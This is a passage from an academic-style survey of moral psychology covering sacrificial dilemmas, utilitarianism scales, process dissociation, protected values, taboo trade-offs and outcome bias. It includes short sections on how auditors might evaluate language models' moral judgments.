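|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | Lenience about wrongdoing at work | 0.25 |
| 2 | 283 | Hypothetical gift to charity | −0.12 |
| 2 | 283 | Identification with all humanity | −0.10 (could be chance) |
| 2 | 283 | Belief that only self-interested acts are rational | 0.16 |
| 3 | 190 | Utilitarian views about aid and climate change | About 0 |
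| 4 | 232 | Impartial choices in seven stories | About 0 |

In the first study, participants judged offences that served no greater good, such as an executive padding his expenses by $3,000 a year. Yet those who approved of more sacrifices judged these offences less harshly. Psychopathy explained part of the link, and some of the rest may come from the general leniency that Gouiran and Cova found among reflective people.

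In the second study, participants imagined receiving a $100 bonus and chose how much of it to give anonymously to a charity for people in developing countries. Those who approved of more sacrifices gave slightly less. After Kahane and colleagues controlled for psychopathy, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, but those who approved of more sacrifices still didn't give more. Participants were also more willing to sacrifice someone when they themselves would be among those saved, although an impartial person should count her own life the same as anyone else's. More psychopathic participants were especially likely to say they would actually make the sacrifice in those cases.

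The third study asked about views that utilitarians typically hold, for example that rich people in the West ought to help poor people abroad. Approving of sacrifices was unrelated to these views. The views did correlate with larger hypothetical gifts (0.49), so the questions were measuring something. Psychopathy was unrelated to approving of sacrifices in this study, unlike in the other three.

In the fourth study, the stories stated which choice would do more good, because a utilitarian who thinks aid is wasted would oppose giving it. For instance, a man could save his mother or a peace negotiator, and a donor could save one life at home or several abroad. Approving of sacrifices was still unrelated to making the impartial choice in these stories. Kahane and colleagues also let participants give away part of a real bonus of up to $1, and the amount they gave was unrelated to approving of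 sacrifices. But it was also unrelated to psychopathy and to impartial choices in the stories, and 41% of participants gave nothing, so the gifts were probably too small to be a good measure of anyone's values.

Finding no link is weaker evidence than finding a negative one. The fourth study had only 232 people, so its result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.17 in the direction a utilitarian would hope for. But a strong link would have shown up in at least one of the studies.

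Kahane and colleagues argue that this should not be surprising. Someone who approves of pushing the man only has to set aside one rule against harming people in one unusual situation. She may still think that lying is always wrong, that criminals deserve to suffer, or that she owes nothing to foreigners. She may think only that it is better to save more people when the difference is large, whereas a utilitarian would, other things being equal, also sacrifice 50 people to save 51. Like a utilitarian, an egoist rejects most ordinary moral rules, though for his own benefit, so he also has no objection in principle to pushing the man.

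### Two parts of utilitarianism

In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, the same research group (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) then built a questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, to measure two parts of utilitarianism separately. Instrumental harm is harming some people as a way of benefiting more people. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone's well-being, however distant they are, even when this requires personal sacrifice. The group began with 94 statements and revised them on the advice of 11 moral philosophers, including the utilitarian Peter Singer. After 960 people had rated the remaining statements, the group kept nine.

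Four of the nine items on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale concern instrumental harm. One of these is the claim that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds. The other five concern impartial beneficence, and include the claim that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one. Among 282 new participants, the two sets of items were related to personality in quite different ways.

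| Measure | Instrumental harm | Impartial beneficence |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.30 | −0.09 (could be chance) |
| Empathic concern | −0.16 | 0.33 |
| Identification with all humanity | −0.19 | 0.33 |
| Hypothetical gift to charity | 0.03 (could be chance) | 0.40 |
| Approval of sacrifices in dilemmas | 0.32 | 0.21 |

People who felt more concern for others were more likely to accept demanding duties to help and less likely to accept harming someone as a means to an end. Accepting both follows from utilitarianism, but in these participants the feelings behind one seemed to work against the other. The two parts of the scale, which measured these attitudes, correlated at only 0.14, and just 4% of participants averaged 5 or more on the whole seven-point scale.

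The correlation was much higher, at 0.75, among 81 people who worked in or studied moral philosophy. This makes sense, because a philosopher who accepts utilitarianism has reason to accept both of its implications. But the figure may be too high for philosophers in general, because Kahane and colleagues deliberately recruited from institutions that lean towards utilitarianism and others that lean against it. A sample with many people at both extremes tends to give a higher correlation.

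The last row of the table fits poorly with their earlier conclusion, because people with more impartial concern were somewhat *more* likely to approve of sacrifices. Kahane and colleagues call this link puzzling and suggest that the new dilemmas may have had a different effect because the questions were about what a third person should do. But the fourth of the earlier studies also asked about a third person, and it found no link with its own measure of impartial concern.

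In *Switching Tracks* (2020), Everett and Kahane argue that sacrificial dilemmas capture only one of the points where utilitarianism conflicts with common-sense morality. This claim holds despite the correlation of 0.21, which is far too weak for a psychologist to infer one attitude from the other.

### Separating concern for outcomes from indifference to harm

A person can approve of a sacrifice because she gives a lot of weight to the lives saved or because she gives little weight to the harm. A single yes-or-no answer can't separate these reasons. Process dissociation, which Patil and Simpson used to study reflection, separates them by adding cases in which the harm isn't worth it. For example, a matching version of the crying baby case might have soldiers who only want to steal the villagers' food.

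Let *C* be the rate at which a person rejects harm when it does not maximise welfare, and *I* the rate at which she rejects it when it does. The method assumes that with probability *U* she answers by the outcome, so she rejects the harm only if it isn't worth it. When she doesn't answer by the outcome, she rejects the harm with probability *D*, whatever it would achieve. Otherwise she accepts it. So

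*C* = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*

*I* = (1 − *U*)*D*.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *U*, and the second line then gives *D*:

*U* = *C* − *I*

*D* = *I* / (1 − *U*).

*U* is the person's "utilitarian" inclination and *D* her "deontological" inclination. Suppose Dora and Eric answer a set of such cases.

| | *C* | *I* | Worthwhile harms approved | Other harms approved | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
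| Dora | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Eric | 0.3 | 0.1 | 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.125 |

On the usual score, which counts only the worthwhile harms, Eric looks much more utilitarian than Dora. But he also approves of 70% of the harms that aren't worth it, and the outcome affects his answers less than it affects hers. He approves of so many sacrifices mainly because he has little objection to harming people.

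The formulas depend on the assumption that people consider outcomes first. Faye rejects 90% of the harms that aren't worth it and 80% of those that are, so her *U* is 0.10, half of Eric's. If people instead apply a rule against harm first, and consider outcomes only when the rule doesn't stop them, then Faye decides 80% of cases by the rule and half of the rest by outcomes. That gives her a *U* of 0.50, while Eric's becomes about 0.22. Which of them cares more about outcomes therefore depends on whether people consider outcomes or the rule first, and their answers alone don't show that. Dora has a higher *U* than Eric on either assumption.

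### The reply to Kahane

In *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), including Joshua Greene, used process dissociation to re-examine the findings about callous people. Across seven studies, they replicated many of the main results of Kahane and colleagues with the usual scoring. When they separated the two inclinations, antisocial people had a weaker "deontological" inclination but not a stronger "utilitarian" one. Like Eric, these people objected less to harm but did not care more about outcomes. Conway and colleagues also found evidence that ordinary people's "utilitarian" answers partly express a moral concern to minimise harm.

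These findings may explain why the usual score has so little relation to generosity. If some people approve out of concern and give more to charity, while others approve out of callousness and give less, the two tendencies could cancel out. Kahane and colleagues controlled for psychopathy to rule this out and still found no link. But a short questionnaire measures callousness imperfectly, so controlling for it may remove only part of its effect.

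The two groups also mean different things by "utilitarian". For Conway and colleagues, a judgment is utilitarian if it favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives or philosophy. Bartels and Pizarro imagine a man who likes the idea of pushing someone off a bridge. If the push would also save five people on the track, his judgment is utilitarian in Conway and colleagues' sense. That is a reasonable way to label his answer, provided nobody takes the label to describe the man as well.

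Kahane and colleagues have a related objection to *U*. A follower of W. D. Ross, who thinks a weightier duty to help can override the duty not to harm, would reject harm less often when it saved more people. Her *U* would be above zero, but she is a deontologist because she gives the duty not to harm weight of its own, which a utilitarian does not. *U* also doesn't show whose welfare a person cares about. Dora might respond to the number of lives saved only when they are the lives of her compatriots.

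Conway and colleagues also surveyed philosophers and found that those who called themselves utilitarians or consequentialists were especially likely to endorse sacrifices, so answers to the dilemmas are related to the theory. But utilitarians are rare, so it is much safer to infer people's answers from their theory than their theory from their answers. Suppose 5 people in 100 are utilitarians and all five would turn the trolley in the switch case, along with 75 of the other 95. Only about 6% of those who would turn it are then utilitarians. If the five would also push the man off the footbridge, along with 10 others, a third of those who would push are utilitarians. The footbridge is the better test in this example, but calling everyone who approves of pushing a utilitarian would still misclassify most of them.

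### Rules that require action

In most sacrificial dilemmas, people who reject the harm also choose to do nothing. Someone who dislikes intervening whatever the situation will therefore look like a deontologist, even when researchers use process dissociation. The CNI model, which Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) defend in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, adds dilemmas in which a moral rule *requires* action, such as saving a life. The rule can forbid or require the act, and the act can do more good than harm or more harm than good, which makes four kinds of dilemma.

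Researchers use the pattern of answers to estimate sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). The letters C and I mean different things here than in process dissociation. Someone who refuses to kill scores high on inaction if they also refuse to step in to prevent a death, and high on norms if they do step in.

Baron and Goodwin reject the model. They argue that a preference for inaction is one explanation of deontological answers, not an alternative to them, because "first, do no harm" is itself a rule. They also think it is nearly impossible to replace a rule that forbids an act with an equally strong rule that requires it, because most people think killing is worse than letting someone die. When they asked participants which choice a moral rule favoured in each dilemma, many disagreed with the researchers.

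Gawronski and colleagues concede that a preference for inaction can follow a moral rule and that some of their labels were misleading. They reply that the model describes only patterns in people's answers, not the thoughts behind them, and that any difference in strength between the two kinds of rule will show up in the estimates. This reply defends the model as a description but limits what a psychologist can conclude from it. A participant who sees no rule where the researchers see one will score low on norms, however much she respects the rules she does recognise. A high score for inaction could come from Clara's principle about causing harm or from a habit of answering "no". Calling the preference for inaction a bias would require taking a side in the dispute between Baron and Quinn over acts and omissions.

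### From a bad measure to a bad theory

These studies give good reasons to think that the usual dilemmas measure utilitarian thinking badly. Paytas shows that utilitarianism isn't the wrong benchmark just because callous people do well by it, using a case he adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You and a stranger are trapped in collapsing wreckage. You can save either your own life or the stranger's leg, and she will survive whichever you choose.

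Utilitarians and deontologists agree that you may save yourself, and Paytas thinks this is the correct choice on both views. A cold and selfish person would reach that answer at once, while an exceptionally generous one might wrongly conclude that she ought to die to save the leg. Paytas admits he is guessing about how such people would answer, but his argument doesn't depend on the guess. If a survey found that selfish people were the most likely to choose to save themselves, nobody would take this as evidence that the choice was wrong.

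In another of his examples, which he takes from Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, a family can no longer cope with a mentally ill mother and has to decide whether to move her into a nursing home. A very loyal son may refuse because he imagines the guilt he would feel as he drove away. A colder son might make the better decision because he would feel no guilt.

In both examples, we have independent reasons to think that one answer is right. People don't agree about the footbridge case, so the examples can't show that callous people are right about it. They show only that a callous person's approval is poor evidence against pushing the man. If callous people would approve of the push nine times in ten whether or not utilitarianism is true, learning that they approve shouldn't change anyone's credence in utilitarianism.

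Paytas also distinguishes a good judgment from a good judge. If utilitarianism is true, a callous person who would push the man has judged that case correctly, but he would probably judge wrongly when asked whether to buy a luxury or give the money to famine relief. Suppose a utilitarian writes a test with ten questions about sacrifices and ten about helping strangers. A callous man gives the utilitarian answer to eight of the sacrifice questions and one of the helping questions, while a kind woman gives it to four and seven. He scores 80% to her 40% on the sacrifice questions, but only 45% to her 55% on the whole test.

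So the ranking that troubled Bartels and Pizarro depends on asking only about sacrifices. A utilitarian can accept all their findings and reply that psychologists should ask about a wider range of cases. To show that utilitarianism is the wrong benchmark, a critic needs an argument about the theory itself, such as Quinn's appeal to a person's authority over his own body.

The findings weaken Greene's argument that "utilitarian" answers deserve more trust because they come from careful reasoning. Paytas is right that the argument survives if only a minority of the people who approve of the sacrifice are callous. But if some people approve because they lack a feeling, their answers don't support the claim that reasoning favours the sacrifice, and psychologists have to separate them from the people who thought it through.

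### Scoring an AI judge by the sacrifices it approves

An auditor who records how often a language model approves of sacrifices faces the same problem as a psychologist studying Dora and Eric. In the experiment by Pfeffer and colleagues, o1-mini often approved of pushing the man and GPT-4o never did. o1-mini may have been more responsive to the number of lives, or less inclined to reject harm. The results can't distinguish these explanations because the sacrifice was worthwhile in both cases the experiment used.

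Adding cases in which the harm isn't worth it would help. Suppose a model approves of 90% of worthwhile sacrifices and 85% of the others. Then *C* is 0.15, *I* is 0.10, and *U* is 0.05. An auditor who looked only at the 90% figure would call the model strongly utilitarian, although it approves of nearly any harm a user describes and might simply agree with whatever the user proposes. The auditor would also need cases in which the rule requires action, because a model that usually advises against intervening would otherwise appear to respect rights.

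She should test impartial concern separately. Most people in these studies, who were mainly American online workers and students, didn't combine the two parts of utilitarianism as the philosophers did, so she can't assume that a model does. She could ask the model how much a user should give to strangers abroad. She could also change who benefits from a sacrifice and see whether the model approves more readily when the user or the company that built it would gain.

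An auditor who uses utilitarianism as her standard can still count each approval of a worthwhile sacrifice as correct, whatever led the model to give it. But a high score on those cases gives her little reason to trust the model with a charity's budget.

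## Refusals to trade sacred values: bias or principle

Anyone who runs a hospital or a charity has to decide how much to spend on saving a life, since money spent on one person can't help another. But many people say that no amount of money is worth a life, a species or an ancient forest. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, call a value protected if a person resists trading it for other values, especially economic ones. Bartels (2007), in *Accounting for Some of the Flexibility of Morally-Motivated Judgment and Decision Making*, describes the usual test, in which researchers ask people about an act such as causing the extinction of a fish species. Those who answer that it is unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits" have a protected value for fish species.

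Baron and Spranca think these values come from deontological rules about actions. If so, people who hold them should care about whether they take part in a transaction, whatever its results. From this, Baron and Spranca predicted five properties. The first is insensitivity to quantity, so someone may think that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one. The second is agent-relativity, meaning the rule governs a person's own choices more than other people's. Someone may refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if another person will buy them and the refusal saves no trees. The other three are that people see the rule as a moral obligation, feel angry at the thought of a trade-off, and tend to deny through wishful thinking that they have to make one. *Protected Values* reports that each property correlated with resistance to trade-offs across five experiments.

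### Johnny's liver transplant

The psychologist Philip Tetlock puts more emphasis on community membership. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so its members may not weigh it against ordinary goods. In a routine trade-off, people exchange one ordinary good for another, such as money for a house. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one life against another.

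In one experiment, 228 people each read one of eight stories about Robert, a hospital administrator who could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could spend on equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. In the tragic version, the only available liver could go to Johnny or to an equally sick six-year-old boy. Robert decided either quickly and easily or after long and difficult thought, and he either saved Johnny or chose the alternative. Tetlock and colleagues combined participants' ratings of Robert's decision into a measure of outrage from 1 to 7.

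| Trade-off | Average outrage after a long, difficult decision | Average outrage after a quick, easy decision |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: Johnny or the money | 4.48 | 3.23 |
| Tragic: Johnny or the other boy | 3.18 | 4.37 |

People thought better of Robert when he deliberated for a long time over which of two boys to save, but worse of him when he deliberated over whether to save Johnny or keep the money. Outrage was lowest (1.51) when he saved Johnny at once and highest (5.71) when he thought for a long time and then kept the money. People judged him more harshly for hesitating even if he saved Johnny in the end. Those who read a version with this taboo choice were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, though they allow that the story may have just made the need for medical resources more obvious.

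Communities disagree about which trade-offs are taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked politically active students about selling things such as votes, organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians were hardly annoyed. Socialists also objected more than the others to ordinary market transactions.

The taboo can also depend on how the choice is described. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when it is presented as routine or tragic. Robert might say that the $1 million would pay for other patients' treatment. Listeners who hadn't thought of that have learned something and can reasonably change their minds, but if they already knew it, the change looks like a framing effect.

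### The trouble with infinite weight

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, argue that people can't act on such absolutes consistently. Suppose a life is worth *w* dollars, and an act has a probability *p* of costing a life and a benefit of *g* dollars. On an expected-value calculation, the act is worthwhile only if

*g* > *p* × *w*.

If *w* is infinite, the right-hand side is infinite for any *p* above zero, and no benefit is enough. Yet people will cross a street to collect $1,000. If the chance of being killed on the way is 1 in 10 million, someone who thinks the trip worthwhile places a finite value on her life, less than $10 billion. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly argues that a robot that took "do not kill" strictly might refuse to drive at all, since any drive could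 kill someone.

Infinite values also cause trouble when officials try to combine people's preferences. If one person in a survey gives a forest infinite value, the average is infinite, whatever everyone else says. If another gives infinite value to the medical treatment that logging would pay for, the officials can't decide between the forest and the treatment.

A defender can reply that the calculation treats a protected value as a weight on outcomes, whereas Baron and Spranca describe it as a rule about actions. A rule against selling people doesn't forbid anyone to cross a street. This reply works well for rules against particular kinds of transaction, but less well for a rule against causing extinctions, because someone has to decide how large a risk of extinction would break the rule. Baron and Leshner suggest that people may treat very small probabilities as zero. That may be harmless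 in a single decision, but a policy repeats the risk. If each decision carries a 10% chance of wiping out a species, the chance of losing at least one is about 90% after 22 decisions.

### How firmly people hold their absolutes

To test the effect of probability, Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to imagine they were officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches to the extinction of several species, and the possible benefits from cheaper wheat in the United States to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. The table shows the share of cases in which people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain. The middle column covers cases in which they had said that, for that pairing of harm and benefit, the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or unacceptable even then.

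| Chance of harm | Approval with a protected value | Approval without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

Many people who had given an absolute answer therefore accepted a small enough risk. Some probably hadn't meant it literally, since people gave an absolute answer in 11% of the cases where the harm was only a stomach ache for one eater in a million. In another experiment, 52 people judged harms such as a species extinction or the painful death of a dolphin. The number of occurrences affected their approval about as much for protected values as for others, although an absolute value shouldn't depend on the number. But in the wheat study, people still refused more than half the time when the risk was 1 in 10 million, as they should if they meant what they said.

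Asking for counterexamples had less effect. Baron and Leshner read 13 situations to 50 students, who on average called 57% of the situations unacceptable whatever the benefits. When the students then tried to think of benefits that would justify each one, they succeeded about half the time, but they gave up only about 10% of their absolute judgments. In a later experiment, people who thought about counterexamples for half the items reduced their protected values on those items from 48% to 34%, and hardly changed their answers on the rest. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held." The results for probability support that description better than the results for counterexamples.

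Even someone who finds a counterexample may not have conceded much. Bartels quotes the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who grants that killing an innocent person might be permissible if it would save a whole nation. Fried denies that this makes right and wrong always matters of degree, because he thinks the ordinary categories of judgment stop applying in a catastrophe. Similarly, someone who would cut down a forest for a cure for cancer has not thereby agreed to consider a timber company's offer. Fried still has to say where a catastrophe begins, which is hard, but critics can't refute someone's refusal to make an everyday trade just by describing an extraordinary benefit.

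### The wood and the hospital wing

So far, both sides of the dispute have assumed that the two goods can be ranked. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that sometimes neither of two options is better than the other, yet they aren't equally good. His reasoning is now known as the small-improvement argument.

Suppose Helen, a town councillor, has to choose between preserving an old wood and using the land for a hospital wing with 20 beds. After careful thought, she believes that neither is better. She might conclude that they are equally good. But then an improvement to one of them, however small, should settle the matter. A wing with 21 beds is better than a wing with 20, so if the wood is exactly as good as the 20-bed wing, the 21-bed wing must be better than the wood:

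if wood = 20 beds, and 21 beds > 20 beds, then 21 beds > wood.

Helen doesn't think the extra bed settles anything. So she can't consistently think that the wood and the 20-bed wing are equally good.

The argument relies on Helen's judgment that neither option is better, and a sceptic will say that one is better and she just can't tell which. Another philosopher, Ruth Chang, accepts that neither option is better in cases like this and that they aren't equal either, but she thinks they can still be compared. She says they are "on a par", a fourth relation in addition to the usual three of better, worse and equal.

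Three claims are easy to confuse. Two goods are incommensurable, in Chang's preferred sense, if no common unit measures both. Raz used the word for the stronger claim that neither option is better and they aren't equal. Two options are incomparable if no relation of value holds between them at all, including parity. One good is lexically prior to another if any difference in the first outweighs any difference in the second, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties.

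*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that no consistent utility function could completely represent human values, because liberty, equality, mercy and other values have no common measure, a view it takes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. But a teacher can rank essays that differ in clarity and originality without a unit for either. The lack of a unit prevents a complete ranking only if some of the options are also on a par or incomparable.

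A protected value is closest to lexical priority. Someone who ranks species lexically above money finds the choice easy, because she always chooses species, but she faces the full problem about tiny probabilities. Helen finds her choice hard and doesn't face that problem. But her reasoning doesn't support an absolute refusal, since she might readily give up the wood for a hospital with 500 beds. The small-improvement argument shows only that a slightly better offer may fail to settle a choice, so someone who refuses every possible offer needs a different argument.

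### Refusing to name a price

Raz thinks that being willing to exchange a friend for money is incompatible with being a friend, because refusing to consider such exchanges is part of what friendship is. Tetlock and colleagues call this idea constitutive incommensurability and use it to explain why people disliked Robert's hesitation. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, similarly observe that people find it offensive as well as difficult to estimate what their children are worth in money. Elizabeth Anderson, whom Baron and Leshner quote, makes the related complaint that cost-benefit analysis has no place for higher goods that people value as unique and irreplaceable.

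Chang objects that a person can refuse to sell a friend because she thinks friendship is worth far more than money. Her refusal then shows how she ranks the two, not that she can't compare them. This seems right about many refusals, but Raz also has a point that people may be objecting to a kind of transaction. To take an example along his lines, a man may feel insulted if a stranger offers him $10,000 to stay away from his wife for a month, then accept a job that pays $10,000 for a month abroad. A critic might infer that a month with his wife is worth less than $10,000 to him. The man could answer that he will accept being apart for the sake of work but won't let a stranger pay him to stay away from her. That objection doesn't commit him to valuing the month infinitely.

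The argument depends on the person's role. A father who works out what he would accept in exchange for his son has failed as a father, whatever he decides, but an administrator arguably fails at his job if he refuses to consider what else $1 million could do for patients. Participants who faulted Robert for thinking at length may have been judging him as though he were Johnny's father. A hospital's budget also implies limits on what it will spend to save a life, even if no one on the staff will state them.

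### Two ways of asking about a dam

Insensitivity to quantity would be the most damaging of the five properties, because it suggests that people ignore what they claim to value. In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin (2007) found that whether people show this insensitivity depends on how researchers test for it. They gave 74 students three scenarios. In one, a dam threatens 20 species of fish, and opening the dam would save them but wipe out some species downstream.

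Half of the students followed a procedure from Ritov and Baron. They read that two species downstream would die, and gave the largest number of extinctions at which they would still open the dam. The other half followed a procedure adapted from Connolly and Reb, and said whether they would open it if it killed 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species. Bartels and Medin treated a higher limit as greater sensitivity to quantity. Students with more protected values set lower limits under the first procedure (a correlation of −0.57) but higher limits under the second (0.38).

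Each student saw only one procedure, so no individual reversed an answer. But if the two groups were alike, the procedure determined whether students with protected values were more or less willing than others to do harm for a greater benefit. Bartels and Medin suggest that the first procedure draws attention to whether one should cause any harm, and the second to the balance of harm and benefit. They compare this to the owner of an heirloom, who is reluctant to sell it at any price but, once she decides to sell, may hold out for the best price because she respects it.

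These results make it hard to argue either that people with protected values ignore consequences or that each refusal expresses a settled principle, since a settled principle shouldn't depend on the layout of a questionnaire. Bartels later found a similar pattern with policy decisions. People's moral rules affected their approval when they judged one policy at a time, but when they judged two side by side, the total harm mattered and the difference between doing and allowing harm did not.

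The limits are also a poor measure of sensitivity to quantity. Someone who would open the dam to save 20 species if it killed up to five, but not six, pays close attention to the number. She counts an extinction she causes as about four times as bad as one she allows, and whether that is an error is the familiar dispute about omission bias. A better test would change the number of species saved from 20 to 200 and see whether her limit rises. High limits are ambiguous too. Baron pointed out to Bartels and Medin that students who would open the dam at every number offered, or at none, may have had a fixed preference for acting or not acting and ignored the numbers.

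Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that in environmental scenarios, people with protected values tended to feel obliged to act. People with strong protected values also gave the same answers whether the outcomes were described positively or negatively, while people with few protected values were easily swayed by the description. The people who refused to trade therefore did better by the standard of consistency under rewording.

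### Mistakes on any theory

Denying a real trade-off is a mistake about the facts, like Anna's belief that the vaccine kills 50 in 10,000. In one of Baron and Leshner's experiments, people imagined that they were president and had to cut one of two programmes. When both programmes involved protected values, they said in 23% of cases that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12% for other values. If the budget really can't cover both, a deontologist should want them to know it as much as a utilitarian does. But a critic first has to show that the trade-off is real, and Baron and Leshner acknowledge that conflicts between protected values may really be rarer than other conflicts.

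Ignoring quantity within a single value is usually a mistake as well. If losing one species is bad, losing five is worse, all else equal, and someone who cares about species has more reason than anyone to agree. This mistake isn't limited to sacred values. Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, found that people value public goods more by their type than by their amount.

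But a critic who accuses people of insensitivity to quantity has to distinguish how wrong they think each act is from how much wrongdoing they see in total. *What's bad is easy* cites the view that one abortion is as bad as 100 as an example of this insensitivity. Someone who says this may mean that each abortion is equally forbidden, which is consistent with thinking that 100 involve more wrongdoing than one. Ritov and Baron, in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that people with protected values had only a weak tendency to disregard the number of acts. For human lives, the philosopher John Taurek did argue in 1977 that five deaths are not worse than one, because no one suffers the sum of the five losses. Few philosophers agree with him, and his argument doesn't obviously apply to forests.

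A person also contradicts herself if she says that no risk to a species is ever acceptable and then accepts a small one. As with the tax answers, the contradiction shows that she must change one of her judgments, but not which one. She could reject the small risk, or she could say that she meant only serious risks and still refuse every offer a logging company is likely to make.

The other features of a refusal are contested. Baron would object to refusing shares in a logging company when the refusal saves no trees, but a deontologist may think that people should avoid taking part in logging even then. A utilitarian can see outrage at Robert's hesitation as pressure on administrators not to think, while Raz can see it as loyalty to a value. Baron and Anderson disagree about whether someone may refuse a trade that she understands when what she gives up by refusing would do more good elsewhere.

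### Taboo trade-offs in language models

Researchers have given language models several choices between lives and property. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) used the story of Heinz, who steals a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. When pressed to decide, all eight models judged the theft justified, mostly on the grounds that life matters more than property. In *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025), Gemini consistently chose to save a stranger rather than an irreplaceable artifact from a burning building. DeepSeek sometimes chose to save a vault of artifacts rather than people, citing the artifacts' long-term value.

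People don't always put lives first, at least in a game. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), which tests models on trolley problems, includes millions of human votes on the same dilemmas. Seventy-four percent of voters would let the Mona Lisa be destroyed to save five people, but only 57% would give up their life savings to do the same.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) goes further and calculates a model's exchange rates between goods. It uses the model's choices between outcomes to fit a curve for how much the model values different amounts of each good, then works out how much of one good equals a given amount of another. It reports that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. This looks like a bias on nearly any theory. But the method can't easily show whether a model has a protected value, because it converts all choices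 into exchange rates. A model that always put lives before money would appear to value them at a very large amount of money. The rates may not be stable either. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that a model's preferences between countries shift with the context in which people use it, and tests whether its exchange rates between outcomes such as lives and money shift too.

Some models refuse trade-offs that people accept. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models had to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Their choices matched people's when one patient had the stronger claim in every respect. When the considerations conflicted, models often treated a patient's record of serious crimes as decisive, even when he had children to support. This resembles lexical priority, but the choice is a tragic trade-off, in which Tetlock would expect people to weigh both sides.

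*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether models' choices among seven moral principles are transitive, meaning that if a model prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Only GPT-5.2 came close, and even it was not consistent across every set of cases. Failing this test does not necessarily show incoherence. Helen could fail it if someone made her choose between each pair of options. She might pick the 20-bed wing over the wood, the wood over the 21-bed wing, and the 21-bed wing over the 20-bed wing. Those choices form a circle, but she is confident only about the last one and regards the other two as open. An auditor could tell her apart from a confused judge by letting her answer that neither option is better.

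These studies mostly examine what a model chooses, whereas Tetlock also examined how people judge someone for having to think about the choice. An auditor could give a model the eight stories about Robert and see whether it also condemns him for taking time to think about the money. She could then tell the model that the $1 million would save three other patients. If it still condemned him for thinking about the money, its judgment would discourage administrators from finding out whom their decisions affect.

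## Blame for bad results: outcome bias or moral luck

People judge decisions by results that nobody could have foreseen. Outcome bias is judging a decision, or the person who made it, differently depending on how things turned out, even though what was known at the time was the same. The psychologists who coined the term treat it as an error, but some philosophers think that blame, at least, can properly depend on luck.

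### One operation with two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven pairs of cases like this, students rated the success higher in 44% of comparisons and the failure higher in 9%.

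The physician faces the same odds in both versions. If patients who survive the operation live another 15 years, patients who have it live 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years on average, compared with 10 years of pain without it. That average doesn't change if this patient dies. Baron and Hershey argue that information that arrives after a decision is irrelevant to its quality, because nobody could have used it without being clairvoyant.

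They accept two indirect ways of using results to judge a decision. Someone who doesn't know what the physician knew can take a death as a sign that he overlooked a danger. People can also use results to learn about odds they are unsure of, as they would learn something about an unseen deck by drawing a red card. To demonstrate a bias, researchers therefore have to tell the person judging everything relevant that the decision-maker knew.

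In another experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 40 subjects to rate a man's choice between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. They told the subjects that a fair roulette wheel would decide the gamble and that the man knew no more than they did. On a scale from −30 to 30, his choice of the gamble averaged 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. His choice of the safe $200 averaged 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, although he received $200 either way.

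Opinions of the decision-maker changed too. In the last experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate would choose a deck of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. A red card on the first draw suggested that the unknown deck was mostly red, so switching was unwise after a red card and sensible after a black one. Yet 13 of the 29 students who read that the classmate won both times became more willing to let the classmate choose again, compared with 3 of the 29 who read about two losses.

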